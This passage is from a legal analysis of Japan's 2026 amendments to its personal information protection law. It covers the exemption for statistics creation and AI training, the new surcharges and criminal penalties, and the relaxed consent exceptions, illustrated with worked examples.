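The consent requirement also applied to some foreign companies. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that the APPI can apply to foreign businesses that handle the data of people in Japan while offering them goods or services, and the commission had addressed its 2023 warning to an American developer. The rule could still have burdened domestic companies more, since they are easier for the commission to reach and may depend more on Japanese data. The evidence supports a modest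 version of Matsumoto's argument, that consent rules made careful companies hesitate over particular kinds of data. It gives little reason to think that relaxing those rules would let Japan catch up with the United States or China.

### First reactions

Business groups had opposed earlier versions of the reform but now took a friendlier tone. At the council meeting on 20 April, Toshiaki Higashihara, chair of Hitachi's board and head of Keidanren's digital economy committee, thanked the government for the data bills. He asked it to work closely with business on the cabinet orders and guidelines that would follow. The bills left so much to these orders and guidelines that companies could gain or lose as much from them as from the Diet's decisions.

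Lawyers mostly warned clients against reading too much into the exemption. 河合 and 石川 wrote in January that slogans such as "AI exception" should not lead anyone to think developers could abandon control over their data. They thought it was unclear which AI projects would qualify and whether the conditions would match those the European Union was considering for its own law. They also told ordinary companies to check their existing consents and joint-use arrangements, because flaws in either could now lead to a surcharge. On the day the cabinet approved the bill, 渡邉 and 越田 described it as a reworking of the whole system rather than a set of separate repairs.

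Another lawyer, a member of the data-use panel, welcomed the looser consent rules and considered the penalties balanced. But he feared that the public would struggle to understand the reform's new categories for facial data, contractors and information that can be used to contact someone. He asked the commission to prepare a simpler structure for a future revision.

Critics argued that the bill would reduce people's control over their data and make misuse more likely, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Tsugumasa Muraoka, the governor of Yamaguchi prefecture, told the April council that demand for data was growing but that using it could infringe individuals' rights. He asked ministers to test the design against many uses and to make the handling of personal data transparent.

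## The exemption for statistics and AI development

The Diet enacted the exemption as the government proposed it. Article 2(13) defines statistics creation. Article 30-2 lets an organisation collect publicly available sensitive information, or give personal information to someone else, without consent if the data will be used only for that purpose. Article 31-3 sets similar rules for sharing cookie identifiers and other personally referable information. The ordinary consent rules still apply to any activity outside the definition, however useful it is.

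### What counts as statistics creation

In statistics creation, an analyst extracts information about the elements of a large body of information, classifies, compares or otherwise analyses them, and produces information about the trends or properties of the whole. The result must not be information about individuals. The activity must also be of a kind designated in commission rules as unlikely to harm individuals' rights and interests.

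The description in Article 2(13) fits much of machine learning, though it does not mention AI. Training adjusts a model's parameters until they capture patterns in a large collection of text or scans. The government accepts that AI development can qualify. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the processing must be "comparable to statistical analysis".

The definition requires a large body of information, so it excludes the assessment of a single person. 渡邉 contrasts an analysis of 100,000 people's purchases with a judgement about one person's creditworthiness. The definition sets no minimum number, which could matter for rare diseases, where a hospital may have only a few dozen patients. The analysis must also yield something new. A broker who copies medical records into a new database and sells access to it does not meet this requirement, because copying records does not describe a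 trend.

The main limit on the exemption is its exclusion of information about individuals, which is a broader category than personal information under the APPI. It includes a browsing history attached to a cookie identifier, even if the holder does not know whose history it is. A company therefore could not bring a system for scoring individuals within the definition by replacing their names with numbers. Average spending by people in their thirties in one district does meet the definition, because the figure does not correspond to any particular person.

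The same figure may not qualify if the group is too small. In a newsletter on data services, 渡邉 gives the example of a table that combines municipality, narrow line of business, age, sex and month. Some cells will cover so few people that a reader can identify them, and the table may then count as personal information regardless of what its maker calls it. The newsletter recommends setting a minimum cell size, merging small cells into larger ones and checking whether outside information would reveal anyone.

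Under the low-risk requirement, the commission decides which activities ultimately qualify, so nobody can be certain that a given activity does until the commission's rules exist. In a paper of 1 October 2026, the commission's secretariat treats safeguards against misuse and leaks, and the deletion of data no longer needed, as part of what makes an activity statistics creation. If the final rules follow this approach, a developer without such safeguards would fall outside the definition and have no right to obtain the data, rather than merely being in breach of a condition of the exemption.

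### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

A business generally needs no consent to collect ordinary personal information from the web, so Article 30-2(1) deals only with sensitive information. It lifts the consent requirement if the information is currently public, the business needs it for statistics creation, and the business has published its name and a description of what it plans to create. The APPI's older exception for public information depends on who published it, but the new one applies regardless of the publisher. Once it takes effect, a developer that meets these conditions will be able to collect, without consent, a forum post about a colleague's depression or a blog listing local people with convictions.

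According to 渡邉, the information must be public when the developer collects it. A developer may collect information about a person's illness from a newspaper interview, but not from a private database. In an earlier newsletter on generative AI, 渡邉 and three colleagues add that pages open only to certain people, and information already deleted when the developer tries to collect it, probably do not qualify either.

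The requirement that information be public would not by itself keep a stolen hospital database out of a training set if someone had posted it on the open web. The database would be public in the ordinary sense, and the developer would not have stolen it. The APPI's general ban on improper use still covers data collected under the exemption, so the commission would have some basis for objecting.

The business must also need the information. 渡邉 and colleagues take this to mean that a developer may not seek out sensitive information, and should filter out what it can and rely on the exemption for what gets through. They think developers can still use the four steps in the commission's 2023 warning to OpenAI as a guide. Filtering is harder for pictures and video, where a visible disability or a religious ceremony can reveal sensitive information without any searchable text.

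Their advice is sensible but doesn't fit the exemption's wording well. A developer that filters out medical details because its model can do without them would struggle to argue that it needs the details its filter missed. The exemption works for web crawls only if "need" refers to the collection as a whole rather than to each sensitive item in it. The commission's secretariat plans to explain the necessity condition in guidelines.

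A business may also collect public sensitive information to supply it to someone else for statistics creation, if it announces this. A specialist company could crawl the web once and supply the data to several AI developers.

### Handing data to another organisation

Article 30-2(5) lets a business give personal information to another organisation without consent if the recipient needs it for statistics creation and will use it for nothing else. The business also does not have to keep to the purpose it stated for using the information. A hospital that told patients it would use their records for treatment and billing could therefore supply those records to an AI developer. The developer does not need the patients' consent to acquire the sensitive information either. The recipient can be a business or a public body, and further conditions apply if it is abroad.

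These handovers can include non-public information, because the restriction to public information applies only to collection under Article 30-2(1). They can therefore cover hospital records that contain names and addresses and have never been seen outside the hospital, as the government confirmed to the Diet in May 2026.

The exemption waives only the APPI's own rules. Doctors still owe their patients confidentiality under other laws, and members of the Diet argued at length over how the exemption relates to that duty.

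According to the commission's secretariat, a provider must leave out data that carries a high risk of harm, is unnecessary for the project and is not technically difficult to remove. For example, it would have to remove a column of names from a spreadsheet of blood tests if the developer did not need it. It might be allowed to leave in names scattered through years of doctors' free-text notes, because removing them all is difficult. The government chose not to require every provider to pseudonymise data beforehand because so much of it is unstructured. As a result, recipients are most likely to receive names in free-text records, which also contain the most detail about patients' lives.

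Article 31-3 covers personally referable information. For example, an advertising network may have browsing records that a retailer could match with its own members. The network must usually confirm that the members consent to the match, but the exemption removes this duty if the retailer wants the records only for statistics creation. The conditions are close to those for personal information, and once the retailer has matched the records with its members, it must observe the same limits on using them and passing them on. Without this rule, companies could avoid the limits by exchanging identifiers instead of names.

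The reform makes a similar change for public bodies. They could already provide personal information for compiling statistics, and the amendment extends this exception to the other activities in the new definition, including AI development.

### When a contractor is enough

A company that wants help analysing its own data can hire a contractor under the existing rules without making a public announcement. 渡邉 advises companies to check whether this is enough before using the exemption, because the exemption removes some duties but adds others.

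| | Hiring a contractor | Using the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work the data serves | The client's | The recipient's own statistics creation |
| Supervision | The client must supervise the contractor | The provider has no such duty |
| Publication | No special notice | Both sides must publish details |
| Several companies' data | The contractor must keep each client's records separate | The recipient can analyse the records together |

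The last row matters most to the three retail chains that want to pool their customer records. 渡邉 explains that the commission's published answers on the existing law let a contractor calculate totals for each chain separately and then add them up. The chains could therefore already have obtained a joint table of spending by age and district. But they could not have asked the contractor what share of shoppers use two of the chains, because that requires matching individual shoppers' records across chains.

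It is unclear whether the exemption allows such matching. 渡邉 lists tracking the same user across services among the practices that will probably remain off limits, on the ground that it produces information about individuals. This is right if the recipient keeps the linked profiles or studies particular customers. It is less convincing if the recipient links the data temporarily to calculate a single percentage, because Article 2(13) excludes information about individuals from the product and a percentage contains none. The commission also justified the exemption by citing demand for analysis across several companies' data, which would be much less useful without matching. Its rules or guidelines need to settle this because many pooling projects depend on matching.

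### What the conditions prevent

The recipient's only purpose must be to create statistics. If one of the chains also wants the pooled records for a mailing list, it cannot use the exemption even for the forecasting model. This rule prevents a company from justifying a commercial transfer by attaching a small statistical project to it. Together with the necessity condition, it should also stop a provider from sending ten years of complete records when the project needs only two years of sales figures.

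Instead of obtaining consent, the provider and the recipient must each publish the names of both parties and a description of the planned creation of statistics before the data is handed over. The recipient must keep the notice up for as long as it holds the data, including copies and processed versions that still concern living individuals. A developer that keeps its training set after releasing the model must therefore keep the notice up too. Both parties must announce any substantive change to the project in advance, so the recipient cannot redefine it alone. A new company name can be announced promptly afterwards.

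Publication helps outsiders spot questionable projects, but it helps individuals less. Patients may learn from a notice that their hospital is supplying records to a named developer, but not whether their own records are included. How useful a notice is also depends on its detail. 渡邉 and colleagues ask whether "pre-training a large language model" would be enough or whether a developer must describe its data sources. The commission is still working on the answer.

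The written agreement must state that the handover takes place under Article 30-2(5), which prevents the recipient from later claiming that it did not know about the restrictions. The article does not require the parties to list the data, the permitted processing or the deletion date. Careful companies will include these in the contract anyway, and the commission's secretariat encourages them to keep such records.

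The ban on other uses is stricter than the APPI's normal rule because a business cannot switch even to a closely related purpose. It may use the data only as necessary for the project it has announced, subject to exceptions such as a legal obligation. The ban applies within a company as well as between companies, so a research team that trained a model on hospital records may not share them with the company's sales department. The team may also have to be careful about reusing the records itself. 渡邉 and colleagues think that a second-generation model with a different function or market would probably need a new announcement or another legal basis.

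The exemption does not let recipients pass data on, so a developer that receives records from a hospital cannot use it to give them to a rival, a data broker or a research partner. Article 30-2(11) extends this ban to information that is not in a searchable database, such as loose extracts. A company that collected public sensitive information in order to supply others may provide it to its customers under the exemption, but they may not then pass it on. Each of the three chains must therefore give its records directly to whoever will analyse them, because a chain that received another's records could not forward them.

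This rule also keeps the exemption from becoming a general market in personal data. Without it, each recipient could have announced a new statistical project and passed the data to another, until the original provider no longer knew who held its customers' records. However, researchers who want to check a published result cannot obtain the data from the company that produced the result and would have to approach the original source.

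The APPI's duties to secure data and to supervise employees and contractors apply to everything obtained under the exemption. They guard against theft, which is a risk even if every company is honest, because a large set of named medical records would attract thieves. Article 30-2(14) applies these duties expressly because the normal security rules cover only personal data, meaning personal information organised as a database, and a raw web crawl may not be organised that way.

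As in the 2025 proposal, companies judge for themselves whether their projects qualify. They can face a surcharge if they break the limits on using the data or passing it on, which gives those that could gain from a breach a reason to be careful.

### What the people concerned can still do

People do not get a general right to opt out, but they keep their existing rights under the APPI. The commission's secretariat lists two as applying under the exemption. Under Article 35, a person can demand that a business delete their data, stop using it, or stop providing it to others. Under Article 40, businesses are expected to deal with complaints properly and promptly.

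A person can generally make a demand under Article 35 only if the business has broken certain rules or no longer needs the data, the data has leaked, or its handling threatens the person's rights or legitimate interests. A patient who merely dislikes a technology company having their records has no clear ground for stopping a handover that meets every condition, but one hiding from a violent former partner would have a much stronger case, because a leak of their name and address could put them in danger.

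The right is also limited to data that the business holds in a form searchable by person, such as a hospital's patient database. The raw text of a web crawl may not qualify, and a developer might reasonably reply that it cannot find everything about one person among billions of pages. The developer may also have finished training by the time someone learns of the project, and deleting a record from the training set does not change the finished model.

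A business can still honour requests that the law does not require it to accept. A hospital that lets patients opt out might keep more of their trust, though it would lose some data.

### Five uses

The following cases illustrate the difference between results about groups and results about individuals. Some of the answers could change when the commission issues its rules.

The exemption covers a market report in which a research company uses sales records from several retailers to publish tables of spending by age, district and type of product. The tables describe groups, and the company can sell them freely once nobody can connect the figures with particular people. It must avoid table cells that cover very few people, and it may not give its clients the underlying records. Whether the exemption covers matching individual shoppers across retailers remains uncertain for the reasons given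 above.

The exemption probably also covers training a disease-detection model. If hospitals supply chest scans and diagnoses to a developer to train a model to recognise signs of lung cancer, the model captures how tumours tend to look across thousands of scans, which is information about the properties of the collection. Running the finished model on a new patient is different because it produces a finding about that person. The patient's hospital can do this under the ordinary rules as part of treatment, but the developer could not use the exemption to run the model over stored records and identify people who may be ill. 渡邉 recommends caution about AI that estimates a person's health risk and displays it to them. The difficulty comes from displaying an individual result.

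The exemption does not cover a credit score for a named person, even if the lender calculated it from millions of other people's records, because the score is information about an individual. Officials told the Diet that individual scoring falls outside the definition.

Training a credit model is harder to classify than using one. The model describes how income, debts and missed payments tend to go together, much as the medical model describes tumours. If only the product of training matters, the law should treat the two alike. 渡邉 nevertheless regards AI that infers creditworthiness, political leanings or medical history as either outside the exemption or high-risk, and considers AI that scores job applicants outside it in principle. The best legal support for this distinction is the requirement that the activity pose little risk to individuals' rights. The commission could use its rules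 to exclude models built for decisions about loans or jobs, or allow the training and leave the decisions to other laws. Both approaches would be consistent with Article 2(13), but they would affect banks and recruitment companies very differently.

The exemption does not cover targeted advertising either. A company that uses pooled purchase histories to choose which customers see an advertisement is selecting individuals, which falls outside the published purpose of creating statistics. The same applies if the company trains a model under the exemption and then uses the original records to choose recipients.

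Companies may still benefit indirectly. For example, the pooled records might show that people who buy baby food often change their brand of coffee within six months. A retailer could apply this finding about a group to its own customer list if its stated purposes include advertising. But 渡邉 would not allow a recipient to use even the resulting statistics to improve its own services. That is hard to reconcile with the same newsletter's view that statistics with no link to individuals fall outside the APPI. On that view, a retailer could use what it has learned from the records even though the exemption controls what happens to the records themselves.

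A general language model is the least clear of the five, because developers build and use it in several stages. 渡邉 and colleagues assess each stage separately:

- *Pre-training*, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, probably counts as statistics creation.
- *Fine-tuning* may count if it adds general knowledge of a field such as law or medicine, but not if it adapts the model to a particular person's tastes or behaviour.
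- *Training on human feedback* may count if the ratings concern the general quality of answers and identify nobody. It may not if the model learns what one user prefers.
- *Answering questions* with personal information from a prompt or a connected database needs a different legal basis.

This division is useful because it prevents a developer from describing its whole business as AI development and claiming the exemption for all of it. The conclusion on pre-training is more open to doubt. According to the newsletter, this stage does not create information about particular people because the model is learning patterns of language, grammar and knowledge of the world. That is persuasive for grammar, but knowledge of the world includes facts about named people, and a model that can describe a politician's illness seems to hold information about an individual in some form. Whether this disqualifies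 the training depends partly on how much models retain from their data, and partly on whether the commission accepts measures that stop a model from revealing what it retains.

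## Surcharges, orders and criminal penalties

Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify for the statistics exemption, so enforcing its limits depends heavily on what the commission can do when a company breaks them. The amended APPI lets the commission impose a surcharge to take the proceeds of some violations, lowers the threshold for orders and raises several criminal penalties.

### When the commission can order a surcharge

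A surcharge is an administrative measure, not a criminal punishment, so the commission can impose one without a prosecutor. It can do so even if the company has already stopped the violation. Articles 148-3 to 148-17 contain the rules, and PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) divides the main one, Article 148-3, into five conditions. The company must have committed a listed violation, received money or other consideration for committing or stopping it, and failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. The harm to people's rights and interests must be significant, and the violation must affect more than 1,000 people.

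The listed violations fall into four groups, which the January 2026 plan described in some detail:

- supplying personal information to someone who is likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, or using it at such a person's request
- obtaining personal information by deception or other improper means, and then using it
- giving personal data to a third party without the consent that Article 27(1) requires
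- using data obtained under the statistics exemption for another purpose, or passing it on

The list leaves out some common breaches of the APPI, including use beyond the stated purpose, acquiring sensitive information without consent and failing to keep data secure. These omissions unevenly affect companies that try to use the statistics exemption but do not meet its conditions. As 渡邉 points out, a provider that skips a condition such as the public notice may have shared personal data without consent, which is on the list. But a developer that crawls the web for sensitive information without publishing a notice has acquired it without consent, which is covered only if the developer also used improper means.

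Payment "for stopping" covers a website that unlawfully publishes people's details and then charges them to take the details down.

The January 2026 plan worded the conditions on care and harm as exceptions, so a company would owe nothing if the commission found that it took reasonable care or that the harm was not great. 渡邉 describes the enacted conditions in much the same way, but PwC Legal Japan presents a lack of reasonable care and great harm as requirements that must be met before the commission can act. This difference could decide a case where the evidence on care or harm is weak.

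The surcharge equals the money or other consideration the company received. A firm that spent 10 million yen gathering data and sold it for 30 million would apparently owe the full 30 million, not just the 20 million profit, though a cabinet order will set the exact method of calculation. According to 渡邉, the surcharge is higher for a company that has had to pay one before and lower for one that reports its own violation.

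### An example with 50,000 people

Suppose a firm sells the names, addresses and illnesses of 50,000 people to a marketing company for 30 million yen without asking them, and makes no effort to check whether the sale is lawful. The first row of the table shows the result, and each later row changes one fact.

| Change | Surcharge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million yen | The sale meets all five conditions |
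| The data covers 900 people | None | The violation must affect more than 1,000 people |
| The firm took reasonable care | None | The surcharge applies only to careless or deliberate violations |
| The firm gave the data away | None | Nobody paid for the violation |
| A thief took the data because security was poor | None | Security failures are not on the list, and the firm received no money |

The surcharge in the first row comes to 600 yen for each person whose illness the firm disclosed. Those people receive none of it, because the surcharge is meant to remove the firm's profit, not to compensate anyone.

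The 1,000-person threshold for surcharges works for sales of long name lists but not for sales of short, very sensitive ones. A list of 900 psychiatric patients from one clinic could do more harm than a list of 50,000 kettle buyers, and it might sell for more. The commission could still order the seller to stop, but it could not take the proceeds. The threshold's effect may also depend heavily on whether the commission can add together several sales of fewer than 1,000 names each.

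The firm might show reasonable care if, for example, it had checked each person's consent against records that turned out to be skilful forgeries. The government told the Diet that the standard will vary with the size of the business, the nature and quantity of the information and how the business handles it. Guidelines will explain this further. 渡邉 expects the commission to look at how a company screens its projects, words its contracts, controls access to data, trains its staff and audits their work. According to PwC Legal Japan, a firm must take care throughout the violation, so it loses its defence if it discovers the forgeries and keeps selling.

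On 17 June 2026, a member of the upper house asked about a harder case. A provider hands over data because the recipient says it will use the data for AI development within the statistics exemption, but the recipient instead builds profiles of individuals or a searchable AI system. The head of the commission's secretariat replied that a provider that had taken reasonable care would probably owe nothing, while one that had simply believed the recipient could face a surcharge. 渡邉 concludes that a provider should get a written description of the project, record that it examined the description, and check later that the recipient is using the data as stated. A contract that only forbids misuse may not be enough. A hospital that supplied its records free of charge should owe nothing either way, because it received no payment.

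In its request for the 2027 tax reform, the commission asked the government to stop companies from deducting surcharges from their taxable income, as is already the rule for surcharges under other laws. If the tax rate is 30 per cent and the firm has no costs, it pays 9 million yen in tax on its 30 million yen sale and keeps 21 million. If it cannot deduct the 30 million yen surcharge, it ends up 9 million yen worse off than if it had never sold the data. If it can, it recovers the 9 million yen in tax and breaks even.

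### The European maximum

Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for the most serious violations, which include disclosing personal data without a legal ground, is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the firm in the example had a turnover of 1 trillion yen, a European regulator could fine it up to 40 billion yen for the same sale, more than 1,300 times the Japanese surcharge. For poor security, the maximum is 10 million euros or 2 per cent of turnover, which would be 20 billion yen for this firm, while in Japan it would owe no surcharge for a leak.

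South Korea has approved higher maximum penalties than Europe's. Under an amendment that its National Assembly passed in February 2026, penalties for repeated or serious infringements can reach 10 per cent of revenue, according to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026). For the same firm, the maximum would be 100 billion yen.

These comparisons exaggerate the practical difference because they compare the maximum fine in Europe or Korea with the amount a Japanese company would actually pay. Katsuya Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS that fines in the EU and China, which also bases fines on turnover, are often well below the maximum. He still considered the maximum a strong deterrent because companies have to plan for the worst case.

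The gap also depends on the firm's size. A surcharge of 30 million yen is a serious loss for a name-list broker with a turnover of 500 million yen, because it takes 6 per cent of a year's sales. It is 0.003 per cent of a year's sales for the firm with a turnover of 1 trillion yen.

### When nobody pays for the misuse

The surcharge is well suited to penalizing the sale of data, but less suited to penalizing the misuse most likely to tempt an AI developer, which is keeping the data and using it for something else.

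Suppose a developer obtains the records of 200,000 patients under the statistics exemption to train a model that detects lung cancer. It then also uses the records to improve its appointment-booking software, which was not part of the announced project. This is a listed violation affecting far more than 1,000 people, but nobody has paid the developer to commit it. The developer has gained a better product and perhaps saved the cost of obtaining data lawfully.

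The wording suggests that this gain does not count. Both the January 2026 plan and PwC Legal Japan's summary of the Act refer to money or other benefits that a company receives *as consideration* for the violation, which implies that someone gave the company something in return. An improvement in the company's own software is a benefit, but nobody gave it to the company. The cabinet order on calculation is unlikely to change this, because it can hardly remove one of the Act's conditions.

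The case is less clear when customers pay for the improved software. If it brings in 500 million yen a year, the developer can argue that clinics are paying for a booking system, not for the misuse of patients' records, so the surcharge should be zero. The commission might reply that part of the revenue comes from the misuse, but it would then have to specify how much. 渡邉 expects the main dispute in surcharge cases to be over which gains came from the violation.

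The surcharge is easier to work out for advertising. If a drug company pays the developer 20 million yen to pick out patients from the records and send them advertisements, the surcharge should be 20 million yen, because the payment is directly for the forbidden use. 渡邉 gives advertising as an example of misuse for profit that the surcharge covers.

A developer that misuses data only to improve its own model therefore probably faces an order but no surcharge. This weakens the argument that the surcharge makes up for the loss of consent, since people whose records go to AI developers have at least as much reason to worry about secret reuse as about resale. The Diet could have avoided this by letting the commission estimate the data's value to the company, or by setting a fixed amount for each person affected.

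### Easier orders and requests to other companies

Under the amended Article 148, the commission can order a business to follow a recommendation when important rights and interests are at risk, even if serious harm is not yet imminent. It can also issue an emergency order once serious harm is imminent, without waiting for the harm to begin. For example, if it learns that a broker will send a list of elderly people living alone to a suspected fraud gang next week, it can act before the gang has the list.

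Both recommendations and orders can now require a business to go beyond ending the violation and tell the people affected what happened, publish the facts or take other steps to protect them. In the example of the 50,000 people, an order to stop selling would not affect the copy that the marketing company already holds, but a notice would at least warn people to be suspicious of anyone who calls about their illness. 渡邉 thinks the commission could specify whom the business must notify, when, and what it must tell them.

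Uga welcomed the lower threshold but questioned why a recommendation should normally have to come first. He argued that information is difficult to erase completely once it is online, and that the commission could still use informal guidance with businesses willing to cooperate. However, a recommendation gives a business a chance to dispute the facts before it faces an order backed by criminal penalties. That protection is worth less in cases like the bankruptcy website, where delay adds to the harm.

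The amendment also deals with operators who ignore orders or cannot be found. Article 148-2 lets the commission ask companies whose services support a violation, including hosting providers, cloud providers and search engines, to help stop it. If an anonymous operator of an illegal website never answers the commission, the hosting provider can still take the site offline, and a search engine can make it much harder to find.

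However, the commission can only make a request. Uga would have preferred a power to issue orders, because these companies indirectly support serious violations even if they break no rule themselves. In an April commentary on the bill, 三宅法律事務所 (2026), the law firm where 渡邉 works, said it was unclear how far a company must comply with a request and how the request affects its civil liability. A host may face a claim from its customer if it takes down a site, or from the people whose details stay online if it refuses. An order would have given hosts a clearer defence against their customers, but it would also have let the commission remove online material through companies that had done nothing unlawful.

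### Criminal penalties

The main criminal changes concern people who take or pass on personal information for bad purposes. Prosecutors can bring these charges even if no one has defied an order.

| Offence | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A public official wrongly supplies a confidential database (Article 176) | 2 years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen | 3 years or 2 million yen |
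| A business or its staff wrongly supply or misappropriate a database (Article 178) | 1 year or 500,000 yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |
| A public official wrongly supplies or misappropriates personal information (Article 179) | 1 year or 500,000 yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |
| Anyone obtains personal information by deception, violence, threats or undermining the holder's control of it (Article 180) | No separate offence | 2 years or 1 million yen |
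| A recipient of data under the opt-out procedure lies about who it is or why it wants the data (Article 186) | No penalty | Non-criminal fine of 100,000 yen |

The figures in the first row come from 三宅法律事務所's commentary on the bill, and the others from 渡邉's newsletter on the promulgated Act. Their figures differ for businesses and for the new offence. In April the firm gave a maximum of three years or 5 million yen under Articles 178 and 179, and one year or 1 million yen under Article 180. 渡邉's figures are more likely to be right because 渡邉 wrote after promulgation. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) also reports that the bill raised the maximum from two years to three for unlawful database provision and from one year to two for other data offences. According to A&O Shearman, companies will also face heavier fines.

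Articles 178 and 179 previously applied only to people seeking illicit profit, but they now also cover those who intend to harm the person concerned or someone else. An employee can therefore commit the offence without earning anything, for example by leaking a customer list to embarrass a former employer or by giving a woman's address to her stalker out of revenge.

The new offence in Article 180 applies earlier, when someone obtains the data. A caller who pretends to be a customer and tricks a phone company into revealing that customer's address commits a crime even before using the address or passing it on. 三宅法律事務所 thinks that "undermining the holder's control" could also cover someone who gets around access restrictions, exploits a software flaw or misuses a work computer. A departing salesperson who downloads the whole client database to take to a rival would risk prosecution.

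These offences require an intention to profit illicitly or to cause harm, so they are poorly suited to a company that misjudges whether its AI project counts as statistics creation. Uga praised the new offence and the extension to harmful intent, but doubted that police and prosecutors have time for such cases.

### Do the penalties deter?

A surcharge equal to the gain removes the profit only if the commission catches every violation. If it catches one unlawful sale in four, a firm that makes four sales at 30 million yen each receives 120 million yen and pays back 30 million. To remove the expected profit, the surcharge would have to be four times the payment for each detected sale. Bad publicity, claims for damages and the higher surcharge for repeat offenders add to the expected cost, but a broker that trades under a series of company names may avoid most of them. The commission's small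 staff is unlikely to detect most violations, and consumer organisations still cannot sue.

Opposition parties in both houses called the surcharge too low and too narrow. Critics doubted that paying back the gain would deter a very large company, and an expert witness suggested considering a surcharge linked to turnover, as under the GDPR. The government answered that very large surcharges could discourage Japanese companies from using data and that it had to strike a balance. It said the system had to make a "small start" because this was the APPI's first surcharge.

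The fear of discouraging lawful use is partly justified while nobody knows exactly what counts as statistics creation. A company facing a possible fine of 4 per cent of its turnover might abandon a project that the commission would have allowed. But a company that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, so an honest mistake need not be ruinous even under a much higher maximum. The argument is also hard to apply to people who sell lists to fraud gangs, because the government has no reason to encourage their use of data. Basing the fine on a multiple of the gain would have been a middle course, deterring sellers more strongly without linking the amount to the turnover of large companies.

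The strongest criticism was that the surcharge does not cover security failures. The Japanese Communist Party argued in the upper house that this greatly weakened the deterrent, because serious leaks usually result from poor security. Uga described a company that spends far too little on security, uses the savings to undercut its competitors and then leaks its customers' data. The company would keep even those savings, which he thought would seem unfair to competitors that had paid for proper protection.

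According to 渡邉, the government gave two reasons for not applying surcharges to security failures. These failures range from deliberate and malicious conduct to simple negligence, so a surcharge on all of them would be disproportionate. It would also be difficult to calculate a surcharge from the costs a company had saved.

The variety of failures is a reason to exclude only the minor ones. The conditions on reasonable care, harm and the number of people affected would already exclude many cases. The Diet could also have limited the surcharge to companies that knew of a serious weakness and chose not to fix it.

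It is hard to calculate how much a company gains by neglecting security. If a company employs no security staff for three years, experts might estimate the cost of adequate protection at anywhere from 20 million to 80 million yen a year, so the saving could be between 60 million and 240 million yen. This is a problem only because the surcharge has to equal the gain. The government chose that formula, which works for sales of data, and then cited its limits as a reason to leave out leaks. A regulator that sets fines by turnover and the seriousness of the failure does not need to know what the company saved.

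The government has promised to reconsider both the surcharge amount and the list of violations in the next three-year review. It told the Diet that it would judge the new system partly by counting public notices under the statistics exemption and the commission's guidance, recommendations and orders. However, a low number of orders could result from either good compliance or poor detection.

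## Other changes in the same law

The statistics exemption applies only when the results are not about individuals. The amendment also relaxes the consent requirement in three situations where a business may need to act on information about a particular person. These three do not require the public notice and written agreement that the statistics exemption does, so their limits depend largely on how the commission and businesses interpret a few phrases.

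### Uses plainly not against a person's wishes

When a traveller books a room through a website, the website has to tell the hotel who is coming. Under the old law, this is third-party provision and generally needs the traveller's consent, even though travellers already expect the hotel to be told.

Under the amended law, a business does not need consent to give personal information to third parties, use it beyond the stated purpose or acquire sensitive information if this is plainly unavoidable for performing a contract with the person. Nor does it need consent if the way it obtained the information makes it plain that the use is not against the person's wishes and so does not harm their rights. Commission rules will specify the cases. 渡邉's examples include hotel bookings and a bank that passes on a customer's details to complete a transfer abroad.

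Companies could stretch the exception, because the company that wants the data also judges whether sharing it is against the person's wishes. A chatbot provider might argue that users know such services learn from conversations, so sending their chats to an outside firm for training is not against their wishes. Because companies also write the contracts, one could describe personalised advertising as part of its service and then claim that it cannot perform the contract without sharing the data.

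渡邉 and 越田 reply that the test is what the person would reasonably expect from their dealings with the business, not what suits the business, and that an inconspicuous line in general terms does not make anything clear. This should defeat the chatbot provider's argument today. It may work less well over time, because if most chatbots train on conversations, users will come to expect it even if they never agreed to it and don't like it.

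The commission's rules are therefore the main safeguard, and both houses of the Diet asked for them to set out the scope and criteria. A list of specific transactions, such as bookings and payments, would leave companies little room for broad interpretation. If the rules merely repeat the Act's general wording, each company will decide for itself what qualifies. A company that decides wrongly and shares data for money could face a surcharge for providing personal data without consent.

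### Protecting life and public health

The APPI's existing exceptions for protecting people and property, and for public health and child development, apply only if consent is difficult to obtain. According to 渡邉 and 越田, people tended to read this as covering cases where the person is out of reach or unable to decide, or where there is no time to ask. The amendment adds cases where the business has reasonable grounds for not obtaining consent.

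Suppose several banks want to warn one another about a customer they suspect of running a scam. They could easily ask the customer for consent, but asking would give the customer time to move the money. Under the new wording, the banks would have a good argument for sharing the information without asking. 渡邉 lists information sharing to combat wrongdoing among the expected uses, along with public health and child protection.

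This exception could matter for AI because it can cover systems that single out individuals. If the commission's rules allow it, the banks could use the statistics exemption to train a model on general patterns of fraud. They could not use that exemption to share the names of customers the model flags, but this exception might let them share those names to protect other customers' property.

A health technology company might argue that any diagnostic product promotes public health. 渡邉 and 越田 acknowledge that "reasonable grounds" is open-ended. They advise businesses to record how urgent the need was, what alternatives they had, how the use might disadvantage the person and whether they could explain it afterwards. A company that only wanted to save money by not asking for consent would have little to record.

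### Hospitals as research institutions

Many hospitals do research but exist mainly to treat patients, so it was unclear whether the APPI's exceptions for academic research covered them. The amended Article 16(9) expressly includes hospitals and other bodies that provide medical care. Tanaka and Wachi write in *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments* that this extends to clinics.

The amendment reorganises the research exceptions for acquiring sensitive information and providing personal data to third parties so that they centre on joint research. For example, a private hospital and a software company might study whether a model can predict which patients will return within a month of going home. The hospital could use the research exception to share records with the company if the study is genuine joint research and does not unjustly infringe patients' rights.

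渡邉 says that the exception does not cover work whose real aim is sales or product development. This distinction is hard to make in medical AI, where one study can lead to both a journal article and a product. 渡邉 and 越田 recommend that research contracts state the purpose, what makes the work joint, who owns the results and how far each side may use the data.

A hospital that only wants to supply records for training a model may not need the research exception, because the statistics exemption may cover the handover. The research exception is more useful when researchers need results about individual patients, such as how each patient's illness develops over several years.

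### Contractors that train AI on their clients' data

An insurer that pays an AI service to summarise customer calls can treat the service as a contractor and give it the recordings without the callers' consent. Under the old law, the insurer had to choose a suitable contractor, sign a proper contract and monitor how the contractor handled the data. Using the data for anything beyond the contracted work was already improper, but the law enforced this mainly through the insurer's duty to supervise, and no provision directly required the contractor to stay within that work.

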